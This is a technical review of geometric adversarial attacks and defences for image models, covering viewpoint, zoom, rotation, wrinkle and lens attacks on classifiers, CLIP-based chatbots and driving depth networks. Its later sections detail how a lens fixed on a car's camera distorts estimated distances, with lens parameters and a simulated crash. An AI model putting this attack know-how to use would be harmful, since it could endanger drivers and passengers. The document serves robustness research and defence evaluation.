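The case study is a network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. Durand and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. The verifier certified 16% of a sample of correctly classified images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

These figures are for a network without a serious defence. It was trained with random augmentation (rotations up to 10 degrees, shifts and changes of perspective), but not with worst-case or certified training. In the driving test above, a network trained with only random augmentation also had useless certified limits, and certified training largely fixed that. Certified training might do the same here, but nobody has reported trying it.

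The figures also don't mean that an attacker could fool the network on the other 84% or 99% of images. Durand and colleagues report no search for real errors among these uncertified images, though one would be easy because each test varies one parameter and the images are tiny.

There is some reason to expect it to find few errors for the 10-centimetre movements. Moving 10 centimetres at a height of 50 metres shifts the content of a 32-pixel image by no more than a few hundredths of a pixel, and a network would have to be extremely fragile to change its answer for so little. Slack in the limits is a more likely explanation. In the competition tests, the verifier allowed an extra error of up to 0.01 in each pixel bound, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the runway test used the same setting, the network had to withstand some pixel noise as well as the movement. Alternatively, the calculation may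 have assumed a camera much closer to the ground than an aircraft's would be.

#### The cost of verification

On small photos, most of the computing time goes into finding the pixel limits. For a 5-degree rotation of a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure of Batten and colleagues took 910 seconds, and the faster version of Durand and colleagues took 99. For changes of perspective, the average total time on a laptop was about 50 seconds for digits, 32 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 94 minutes for traffic signs, though most of the traffic-sign time went into analysing the network. A pixel-by-pixel calculation for a 224×224 photo would involve 49 times as many pixels as for a 32×32 one, and the verifier would then have a larger network to analyse.

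### Certified ranges and real zooms

The zoom-lens attack searches magnifications from 0.5 to 5.4, over which an object's size doubles 3.4 times. The certificates cover much less:

| Method and dataset | Certified magnifications | Doublings covered | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Laurel and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.06 | 21.3% | 0.2 seconds |
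| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.9 | 58.8% | Usually under 200 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.9 | 26.4% | About 200 to 2,000 seconds |

An attacker with a phone camera would not have to go far outside these ranges, because the zoom-out range that always caused errors in Hu and Shi's tests is mostly below 0.7. The defence may still help just outside its certified ranges, where Li and colleagues report no sudden drop in accuracy, but an adaptive attacker can search that region freely.

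The wider range matches natural variation better. A flat sign appears 1.86 times as large at a magnification of 1.3 as at 0.7, the same change as when a car drives from 12 metres away to about 6.5 metres. If the sign fills little of the frame, though, the scenery around it changes differently than it would in a zoomed photo, and the certificate does not cover that.

Extending the smoothing method from zoom factors of 0.7 to 1.3 to the attacker's whole range of 0.5 to 5.4 would mean covering a range about eight times as wide. With the same spacing between sampled zooms, certifying one ImageNet photo could take between half an hour and four and a half hours. A photo would also have to pass at every added zoom factor, including those where the object is too small or too heavily cropped to recognise, so certified accuracy could only fall.

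## Changes of viewpoint and large pretrained models

Moving the camera around an object is harder to defend against than rotating or zooming a flat image, because the new view can show surfaces missing from the original photo. The main defence, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on harmful viewpoints from 9% to 60%, even for objects it had not trained on. On real videos, the average gain was only about two percentage points. Models trained on billions of captioned images handle unusual viewpoints better than ordinary classifiers, but they still lose a lot of accuracy.

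### Why a new viewpoint needs a 3D model

Suppose a photo shows a mug with its handle hidden behind it. Rotation, shift, zoom and homographies only rearrange the pixels already in the photo, so none of them can produce the handle. A camera moved a quarter of the way round the mug would capture the handle. To train on that view, a defender needs photos from many sides or a 3D model that software can render from new angles.

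A viewpoint has six parameters, three for the camera's direction and three for its position. A full grid of viewpoints would be as large as one for affine transformations, and the software would also have to render every view, so attackers use the network's outputs to guide their search instead.

Some viewpoints also hide what the object is. A dumbbell seen from one end looks much like a wheel, and a person might mistake it for one too. As with extreme zooms, no defence can be expected to reach 100% accuracy over all viewpoints.

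### Attacks that search for harmful viewpoints

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that fool classifiers, using a renderer that computes how the image changes with the pose. They needed a complete 3D model of every object. ViewFool, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2022, needs only photos of the object from many sides. It reconstructs the object from these photos, then learns a bell-shaped distribution of viewpoints that cause errors.

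In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared ViewFool with random search on undefended networks. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Random search | ViewFool |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.18% | 95.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.12% | 91.50% |
| DeiT-B (vision transformer) | 32.25% | 80.37% |
| Swin-B (vision transformer) | 19.88% | 73.85% |

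Swin-B seems three times as safe as ResNet-50 under random search, but most of that advantage disappears under the optimised attack. A tester who relied on random viewpoints would badly overestimate how safe the newer networks are.

### Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training

Ruan and colleagues propose a defence with the same min-max objective as worst-case training against rotations and shifts, but its inner search is over camera viewpoints.

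#### Rebuilding an object from photos

To render new views during training, they turn each object into a neural radiance field. This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To compute one pixel, the software follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m\,\alpha_m\,c_m, \qquad T_m = \prod_{j<m}(1-\alpha_j).$$

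Here $c_m$ is the colour at the $m$-th point, $\alpha_m$ is the opacity there, and $T_m$ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. Empty air has zero opacity and adds no colour. The front of a mug has an opacity close to one, so it supplies nearly all of the pixel's colour and hides what is behind it.

Training adjusts the small network's coefficients until the rendered pixels match the photos. The network can then render the object from positions where nobody took a photo. The original method is very slow, so Ruan and colleagues used a faster version called Instant-NGP.

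They also built a dataset, IM3D, because existing collections had few categories or a narrow range of viewpoints. It contains 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet categories. In each category, nine objects were for training and one was for testing.

#### Learning where the harmful viewpoints are

An object can fool a network from several unrelated directions, and ViewFool's single bell curve covers only one of them. Ruan and colleagues' own attack, GMVFool, combines several bell curves, 15 in the final version. If $R_i(v)$ is the image of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, and $p_i$ is the distribution of viewpoints for that object, training solves

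$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\, L\big(f_w(R_i(v)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from $p_i$. The second is the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single bad viewpoint, and the network would learn to handle mainly that one.

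The attack needs only the classifier's outputs. At each step, it draws 100 viewpoints, renders them and records the loss for each. It then moves the bell curves towards the viewpoints with higher loss and adjusts the curves' widths and weights.

#### The training loop

Training starts with 50 search steps for every object, which takes 4.5 million rendered images for 900 training objects. Repeating this on every pass would take too much computation, so each later pass updates only one random object per category, using ten steps and about 100,000 images.

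Each object's distribution therefore gets an update only once in nine passes on average, and the network often trains on viewpoints that fooled an earlier version of itself. Ruan and colleagues argue that the distributions are broad enough to stay useful between updates.

Half of the time, the training loop takes an object's viewpoints from the distribution of another object in the same category. This adds variety, and harmful viewpoints tend to be similar within a category, as a comparison of four sofas showed. The network trains for 60 passes, with one rendered view for every 32 ordinary ImageNet photos.

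The camera can go all the way round the object, but it starts four units away and can move only one unit closer or farther. The object therefore appears at most 1.67 times as large at the nearest point as at the farthest, so the defence covers viewing angles much better than zoom.

#### Accuracy before and after training

The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos and on GMVFool's adversarial viewpoints. Both networks classify images into the 100 categories of IM3D.

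| Training | ResNet-50, photos | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photos | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Added common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Added random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Adversarial, using ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial, using GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

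Adversarial training is clearly the strongest method and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary photos. Training on random viewpoints, without any search, provides about half of its gain for ResNet-50 and 70% for the transformer. Random viewpoints may be the better choice for a defender with little computing power, because adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects takes around 400 hours on a graphics processor.

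Ruan and colleagues say that training with ViewFool makes a network overfit to that attack. Their results do not quite fit this explanation, because the ResNet-50 trained with ViewFool did worse against ViewFool (55.12%) than against GMVFool (58.75%). Training with GMVFool instead raised these figures by 4.7 and 0.9 points. With only 100 test objects, differences this small could be due to chance, but the 50-point gain over standard training is too large for that.

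The accuracies in the table also appear to be averages over views drawn from the harmful distribution. If so, worst-case accuracy would be lower, because an attacker could use only the worst view of each object.

The researchers describe the results as accuracy against the attacks after training, which suggests they reran the search on each defended network, but they do not say so outright.

#### New objects, new categories and real photos

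The test objects were new to the network, so the gain carries over to unseen objects. But each belonged to a category with nine training objects, so the tests don't show whether a network that learns about viewpoints from mugs and chairs would also recognise a teapot from an unusual angle if its training photos of teapots were all ordinary ones.

Results on other image collections are more modest. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50.

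| Test images | Standard training | Added random viewpoints | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V, harmful views found by ViewFool | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO, objects from many sides | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D, frames from real videos | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL, real objects from many sides | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| ObjectNet, unusual poses and viewpoints | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |

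On Objectron, another collection of real videos, the gains ranged from 0.45 points for shoes to 5.51 for cameras, with an average of 2.3 over five categories. The standard network already classified 97.67% of the mug images correctly, so these videos contain few views of mugs that fool it. The small gains on such images suggest that a defender whose cameras mostly see ordinary views should not expect a large improvement, though the benefit against an attacker could be larger.

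Alcorn and colleagues had less success with retraining on new poses. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that it helped only with the objects used in training, and they attribute this to the traditional form of adversarial training. The small number of objects is at least as plausible an explanation, since Alcorn and colleagues had a limited set and IM3D provides 900 for training. Adding random views of those 900 objects, without adversarial training, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen objects from 9% to 34%.

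The same paper also certifies robustness to viewpoint changes by smoothing the classifier over random camera positions. Like the certificates for camera motion that rely on a point cloud, this one needs a 3D model, here a radiance field of the object.

### Whether very large training sets remove the problem

CLIP, a vision-language model, learns from image-caption pairs collected from the internet. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for the caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. To classify a photo, the system compares the photo's embedding with those of short captions, one for each possible label. One might expect billions of training images to show most objects from most sides.

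Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, tested several versions of CLIP on ImageNet-V+, a collection of about 100,000 harmful views that GMVFool found. The table compares these results with accuracy on ImageNet photos from 100 categories, probably the same categories as in ImageNet-V+.

| Model | Training pairs | Ordinary photos | Harmful views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 81.1% | 37.1% | 44.0 points |
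| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 86.8% | 53.2% | 33.6 points |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2.5 billion | 88.3% | 66.4% | 21.9 points |

Larger networks and better training data shrink the gap considerably. In the earlier tests, the best undefended network scored only 29.37% on ImageNet-V+. But even MetaCLIP loses 22 points, and this test is fairly easy for it because the images are fixed and nobody searched for its worst views.

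#### Omniview-Tuning

Ruan and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap with Omniview-Tuning, which trains CLIP further on images of the same objects from many sides. They collected 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects, partly by rendering 3D models and partly from real videos. They used another vision-language model to write the captions. It too misidentified objects from odd angles, so they put the correct category in its instructions.

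Before each pass over the data, the method computes an embedding for every view of an object and a weighted centre $c_i$ of these embeddings. It then selects the five views farthest from the centre. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{match}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in O_i} \max\big(d(z_{ij}, c_i) + m,\; 0\big).$$

$L_{\text{match}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions. $O_i$ contains the five outlying views of object $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the embedding of view $j$, $d$ measures distance and $m$ is a fixed margin. The second term pulls the outliers towards the centre, so the mug seen from below gets a description close to that of the mug seen from the side.

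The search only ranks existing images, so it takes much less work than finding new viewpoints with a radiance field. The method also leaves most of CLIP unchanged. For the ViT-B/32 version, it trains 6.6 million coefficients alongside the original 151 million. One pass takes about 12 hours on a GPU for the smaller versions and 60 hours for ViT-L/14.

The table gives the accuracy of two ViT-L/14 models before and after tuning.

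| Test images | OpenCLIP, before | OpenCLIP, after | MetaCLIP, before | MetaCLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 53.2% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 65.7% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| Photos of objects in unusual poses | 52.4% | 57.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| MIRO | 42.3% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet photos | 75.2% | 77.3% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| Sketches | 63.2% | 61.9% | 68.9% | 64.4% |

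OpenCLIP improved on all four viewpoint tests. MetaCLIP, which started out better, improved on the two ImageNet-V tests and got worse on the other two. The method may therefore help less when the original model is better, which may make it less useful for current models.

The largest gains, on ImageNet-V+, are also the least reliable. The tuning data included IM3D, and ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same 1,000 objects. If so, the model had trained on other views of the test objects. The tuning data also included ImageNet training photos, which may explain OpenCLIP's higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos.

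Ruan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on other images as small, which is true of the averages over several datasets, but the loss on individual datasets can be large. With the smaller OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 45.8% on sketches and from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100.

In Omniview-Tuning, choosing the most outlying views instead of random ones raised average accuracy on the viewpoint tests by only about one point. In the earlier work, searching for harmful views gave ResNet-50 a 26-point advantage over using random ones. The difference may come from how it was measured, since all the Omniview-Tuning results come from fixed images and nobody searched for new errors in the tuned models.

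#### When a chatbot uses the tuned model

LLaVA, a model that answers questions and writes captions, uses CLIP to process images. One version of LLaVA described a dumbbell as a white wheel when using the original CLIP, but recognised it when using the tuned CLIP. On ImageNet-V+, tuning CLIP increased the share of the smaller LLaVA's captions that gave the exact category from 20.4% to 26.4%. On real photos of objects in unusual poses, the share barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.5%.

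Ruan and colleagues also tried two versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel perturbations. With these, LLaVA named the category in only 8.7% and 12.7% of its captions on ImageNet-V+. Robustness to pixel changes therefore hurt performance here, much as it did under affine transformations in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### Recognising a rotation and naming a rotated object

A vision-language model can fail on a rotated photo by misnaming the object or by failing to detect the rotation. A geometric attacker wants only the first kind of error. A model whose internal description of an image was perfectly invariant to rotation would give the object the same name at every angle, but it could not determine which way up the image was.

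#### RotBench

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models how far a photo had been turned counter-clockwise, with four possible answers. The table shows the share of correct answers on 50 photos.

| | Upright | 90 degrees | 180 degrees | 270 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
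| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar trouble with sideways photos. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded photos that at least two of their three human judges got wrong, but the gap between humans and models is too wide for this to explain.

Given these results, a defence that used GPT-5 to estimate each photo's rotation and undid it before classifying the photo would leave upright photos alone but turn about half of the sideways ones the wrong way. Niu and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photos. Its accuracy on upside-down photos rose to around 80%, but on sideways photos, whenever accuracy rose at 90 degrees it fell at 270, and vice versa.

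Voting worked better. The system rotates the photo by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, has the model estimate the angle of each version, and subtracts the extra rotation from each estimate. For example, if the photo is at 90 degrees and the model correctly identifies upright and upside-down photos but labels every sideways photo as 90 degrees, three of the four results are 90 degrees and one is 270, so the majority is correct. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%, and its accuracy at the other angles was between 80% and 88%.

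The method takes four model calls per photo and assumes that only quarter turns are possible, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can rotate a photo by another angle, such as 37 degrees. It would also be a risky default in a system that mostly receives upright photos, since GPT-4o's vote was wrong on 14% of those.

#### Naming the object

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues gave models two tasks on the same images. They showed each model an original picture and a second picture turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model had to name the object in one task and decide whether the second picture was a rotated copy of the first in the other, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

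| Model | Photos, naming | Photos, rotated copy | Sketches, naming | Sketches, rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.50% | 94.50% | 92.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.67% | 97.50% | 86.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.67% | 96.50% | 57.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 59.42% | 94.50% | 52.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.58% | 96.00% | 52.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.25% | 96.50% | 50.42% |

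Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object and understand little of its geometry. This fits well with the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which named every object in the photos but did no better than chance at recognising rotated copies. GPT-5.2 did not have this problem with photos, but it recognised only 70% of the rotated copies of characters from unfamiliar scripts.

The perfect naming scores are weak evidence of robustness to rotation. The model was also given the unrotated picture each time and could have used that picture alone. It also had to choose from only seven names, such as dog, guitar and house.

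#### Teaching rotation through the prompt

Qiu and colleagues also tried to teach the models about rotation without retraining them. One method put two worked examples in the prompt, one pair of characters that matched under rotation and one that did not. The other showed a character at four angles in a grid. The table gives the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs of Malayalam letters.

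| Model | No help | Two examples | Grid of rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.8% | 88.3% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.1% | 75.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.1% | 58.5% | 52.1% |

Two examples helped GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B a lot. The grid mostly made Qwen3-VL-30B answer yes more often. It recognised 87% of the matching pairs, up from 2%, but rejected only 23% of the non-matching pairs, down from 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed either way. The test used only 47 letters, so small differences mean little.

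None of this measures whether an attacker can make the models misname an object. Testing that would require showing each model only the rotated picture and searching for the worst angle. With the grid of 775 rotations and shifts, 1,000 photos would take 775,000 queries per model. Both research groups already limited their tests of commercial models because of the cost, so a smaller search would be more realistic. The scores also may not hold for later versions of the models.

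### Wrinkled surfaces

An attack from March 2026 does make vision-language models misname objects, by bending the image as if it were printed on creased paper or cloth. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, add up waves of three sizes that spread from random centres, which gives an imaginary surface height $z(u,v)$. Each pixel then takes its content from a new position:

$$\hat{u} = u + \gamma_u\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad \hat{v} = v + \gamma_v\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

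The content moves most where the surface is steepest, and flat areas stay in place. The factors $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_v$ set the overall strength. The attack needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a small set of random wrinkle settings, combines and alters the most successful ones, and repeats this for up to 350 tries per image.

On 300 photos from 30 categories, accuracy fell sharply for all four versions of CLIP:

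| Model | Original photos | Wrinkled photos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97% | 43% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 98% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 98% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 93% | 42% |

Wrinkled images optimised against CLIP also fooled models that use CLIP to process images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the images fell from 68% to 45%, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 45% to 14%. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also got worse. An attacker who can guess which image model a chatbot contains therefore does not need access to the chatbot itself.

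Geometry is not the only cause of these errors, because Hu and colleagues also change the brightness to imitate shading. They call this adjustment mild, but their settings multiply the brightness by 0.4 to 0.8 at the darkest part of the pattern, so some areas can lose more than half of it. The changes are also visible. GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 for naturalness and the most effective wrinkled versions between 2.29 and 2.72.

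Omniview-Tuning has no training images of wrinkled surfaces, apart from any creased objects that happen to be in its videos. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, protection against one geometric transformation carried over poorly to others, so robustness to new viewpoints would probably help only a little against wrinkles. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 would be a good model for testing this, because one group has tuned it for new viewpoints and another has attacked the original with wrinkles. The test would require running the wrinkle search again on the tuned version, without the change in brightness.

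## Lenses placed on the camera, where invariance is the wrong goal

An attacker who fixes a lens in front of a car's camera can make other vehicles look nearer or farther away than they are. Training on zoomed images may help a classifier cope with a zoom lens, but it cannot fix distance estimates by itself, because an object's size in the image is evidence of its distance. Checks on the camera and comparisons with other sensors are more promising, but there appears to be no published test of such a check against an added lens, let alone against an attacker who knows about the check.

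### How a lens shifts the estimated distance

Monocular depth estimation uses a neural network to estimate the distance to everything in a single image. By the pinhole camera formula from the first section, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $fH/Z$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 75 pixels tall. A lens that magnifies it 1.25 times makes it 93.75 pixels tall. A system that still assumes the old focal length then calculates a distance of $1{,}000 \times 1.5 / 93.75 = 16$ metres.

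Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, call this attack LensAttack. A convex lens makes the car ahead look larger, which could make the victim brake for no reason. A concave lens makes it look smaller, so the victim may brake too late. The attacker needs brief physical access to the camera, for example while the car is parked, but doesn't need to know which depth network the car uses or see the camera's images. The attack assumes that the car relies mainly on a single camera to judge distance.

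The effect follows from the lens equation. For an added lens of focal length $f_a$ (negative for a concave lens) and an object at distance $d_o$, the lens forms an image at distance $d_i$ with magnification $m$:

$$\frac{1}{f_a} = \frac{1}{d_o} + \frac{1}{d_i}, \qquad m = -\frac{d_i}{d_o}.$$

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a concave lens with a focal length of 20 centimetres. The equation gives $d_i = -19.7$ centimetres, so an upright image of the car, 1/61 of its size, forms 19.7 centimetres in front of the lens. A camera 12 centimetres behind the lens is 31.7 centimetres from this image. The car therefore looks as small as it would at $61 \times 0.317 = 19.3$ metres without the lens.

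Zhou and colleagues predict 17.60 metres for this case. Their formula also subtracts the camera's focal length, which they take to be 26 millimetres. For the phone in their tests, this is almost certainly the "equivalent" focal length that makers advertise, and the real one is several times shorter. The formula predicts that a concave lens 2 centimetres from the phone makes a car 6 metres away appear closer, at 5.82 metres, when it should make the car appear farther away. Their predicted distances are therefore probably too low.

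### Results on images, cameras and a simulator

Zhou and colleagues first enlarged or shrank driving photos with software and ran Monodepth2, a widely used depth network, on the edited photos. The last column gives the distance the pinhole formula predicts.

| Change to the image | Estimate before | Estimate after | Pinhole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image enlarged 1.25 times | 21.08 m | 16.44 m | 16.86 m |
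| Whole image enlarged 1.67 times | 21.08 m | 14.00 m | 12.65 m |
| Area around the car enlarged 2 times | 24.66 m | 17.29 m | 12.33 m |
| Area around the car enlarged 3 times | 24.66 m | 11.37 m | 8.22 m |
| Area around the car shrunk to 0.8 | 13.97 m | 14.30 m | 17.46 m |
| Area around the car shrunk to 0.6 | 13.97 m | 14.78 m | 23.28 m |

The 1.25-times enlargement matches the formula closely. Changes to only part of the image have a much smaller effect than the formula predicts, probably because the network also uses the unchanged road around the car.

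The physical tests used an iPhone and a prototype self-driving vehicle with cameras on its roof. The table gives Monodepth2's estimates for a car 12 metres away, with the lens 12 centimetres from the camera.

| Lens and focal length | Distance Zhou and colleagues predicted | Vehicle camera | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m | 11.67 m | 12.67 m |
| Concave, 20 cm | 17.60 m | 12.26 m | 16.73 m |
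| Concave, 30 cm | 15.73 m | 13.07 m | 15.90 m |
| Concave, 50 cm | 14.24 m | 10.64 m | 14.49 m |
| Convex, 30 cm | 6.26 m | 6.17 m | 9.39 m |
| Convex, 50 cm | 8.57 m | 8.03 m | 9.87 m |

Some of these shifts are large enough to be dangerous, such as the drop from 11.67 to 6.17 metres on the vehicle. But Zhou and colleagues expect a real attacker to place the lens only about 5 centimetres from the camera. At 4 centimetres, the nearest position they tested on the vehicle, no lens changed the estimate by more than 1.6 metres at any distance they tried (6, 9 and 12 metres).

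The paper's headline figures are average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure the gap between the network's estimate and the distance the attacker intended, so a low rate means an accurate attack. With the 20-centimetre concave lens, the vehicle estimated 12.26 metres when the attacker wanted 17.60 metres. This counts as a 30% error, although the estimate is only about 2% more than the true distance. Even without a lens, the estimates were between 3% and 15% off.

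The convex average also leaves out cases where the blur was so strong that the software failed to detect the car. The full list of readings in the conference version, *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), matches the published averages only if 10 of the 63 readings are left out. Including them would make the average about 69%. In some other cases, the convex lens had the wrong effect. Two of the phone's estimates for the car at 12 metres rose to more than 14 metres, when they should have fallen.

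In the CARLA driving simulator, a car stopped safely behind a fire truck without the attack but crashed into it with the attack. Zhou and colleagues produced the false distances by editing the simulator's depth map, without running a depth network. The crash therefore shows what a wrong distance can lead to, but adds no evidence that a lens would cause an error of that size.

### Why training on zoomed images is not enough

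If a lens magnifies a car 20 metres away by 1.25 times, a classifier should still label it "car". Training on magnified photos teaches the classifier to give that label at more sizes. A depth network cannot ignore size in the same way, because if its estimate stayed at 20 metres whatever the car's size in the image, it would also stay there when the car actually came closer.

If the defender adds magnified photos to the training set and labels them with the true distance, the network trains on some pictures of a 94-pixel car labelled 20 metres and others labelled 16 metres. If both are equally common and nothing else in the pictures distinguishes them, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 18 metres, which is wrong by 2 metres with or without an attack.

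The ambiguity is exact if the shape of the scene is unknown. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement and Robot Ego-Motion* (2026) shows that multiplying the focal length and every depth by the same factor $\lambda$, while leaving widths and heights alone, doesn't move any point in the image:

$$\frac{\lambda f}{\lambda Z}(X, Y) = \frac{f}{Z}(X, Y).$$

A magnified street therefore looks the same as a nearer street compressed from front to back. With $\lambda = 1.25$, a car 5 metres long would look like one 4 metres long. A network that has learned the usual proportions of cars could in principle detect the difference, but both lengths are normal for cars.

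In practice, networks handle this ambiguity badly. In *Learning Depth from Single Images with Deep Neural Network Embedding Focal Length*, He, Wang and Hu (2018) took 250 pairs of photos, one at a focal length of 50 millimetres and one at 105, moving the camera so that the content looked similar. The true distances in each pair differed by at least a metre. Two depth networks got 89.6% and 87.2% of the pairs wrong. In one pair the distances differed by 2 metres, but one network's estimates differed by only 7.5 centimetres.

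Training could still help against a lens that covers only part of the view, because the enlarged car no longer fits the road around it. A lens over the whole view creates no such mismatch, and it preserves the order and proportions of distances, which the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) calls relative depth. This attack would have little effect on a network that estimates only relative depth, but a car needs the remaining distance in metres to brake in time.

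Adversarial training has also failed against scratches on a lens cover. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), small scratches turned bright lights into streaks that shifted the estimated distance of vehicles. The training stopped working once the researchers searched for new scratches against the retrained network.

### The defences Zhou and colleagues discuss

Zhou and colleagues discuss three defences. They tried out only blur detection, and on a single image.

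An added lens usually blurs either the area seen through it or the rest of the image. Three existing blur-detection methods all found the affected area in one photo from a convex-lens attack. One of them measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, since these changes are smaller in a blurred area. After detecting blur, the system could warn the driver to inspect the camera.

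One successful example is not enough to estimate the detection or false-alarm rate. Rain, dirt and fast motion also blur images, so a sensitive detector might often stop the car needlessly. An attacker who knew about the check would have to keep the image sharp, but attackers already have a reason to do that because blur makes the false distance harder to control. Zhou and colleagues already take blur into account when choosing a lens.

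Their second suggestion is sensor fusion, which combines the camera with sensors that measure distance directly, such as radar or LiDAR (which times reflected laser light). They rate it among the most effective countermeasures but did not test it, and they warn that the camera's false distance could still distort the combined result. The third, proposed only as future work, is a depth network that detects the affected area, sharpens it and restores its size before estimating distance. The system would need to know the magnification to restore the size, and a single image may not reveal it.

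Adding cameras isn't a defence in itself. The attack still worked when Zhou and colleagues put the lens on the middle of three cameras and stitched the images together.

### Comparing sensors

A system can compare the distances it gets from different sensors. Two cameras a distance $b$ apart record the same point at slightly different positions. The gap between these positions, the disparity $d$, gives the distance as $Z = fb/d$.

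In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compute one disparity map from two cameras and another from LiDAR or a third camera. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two maps differ there by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. The system raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels is higher than normal.

On real driving data with simulated attacks, the method detected over 99% of attacks on average, with the false-alarm rate set to 5% or less. The attacks were large patches of laser glare in camera images and fake objects in LiDAR data. With one LiDAR and $n$ cameras, the method can also identify which sensors are under attack, as long as no more than $n-2$ are.

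Zhang and colleagues did not test lenses, but the geometry suggests that a lens covering much of one camera's image should be easy to detect. If it magnifies the image 1.25 times, a point 200 pixels from the centre moves 50 pixels. A small lens that affects only the car ahead might not trigger the alarm, because the two maps often disagree on up to 20% of pixels in normal driving with LiDAR.

If every camera has the same lens, all the disparities grow by a factor of 1.25. Every pair of cameras then places a car at 16 metres instead of 20, so comparing the cameras reveals no inconsistency. LiDAR still measures 20 metres, which corresponds to a disparity of 25 pixels, compared with 31.25 from the cameras. That difference is large enough to count as inconsistent, but beyond about 42 metres it falls below 3 pixels, which is too small for the rule to flag.

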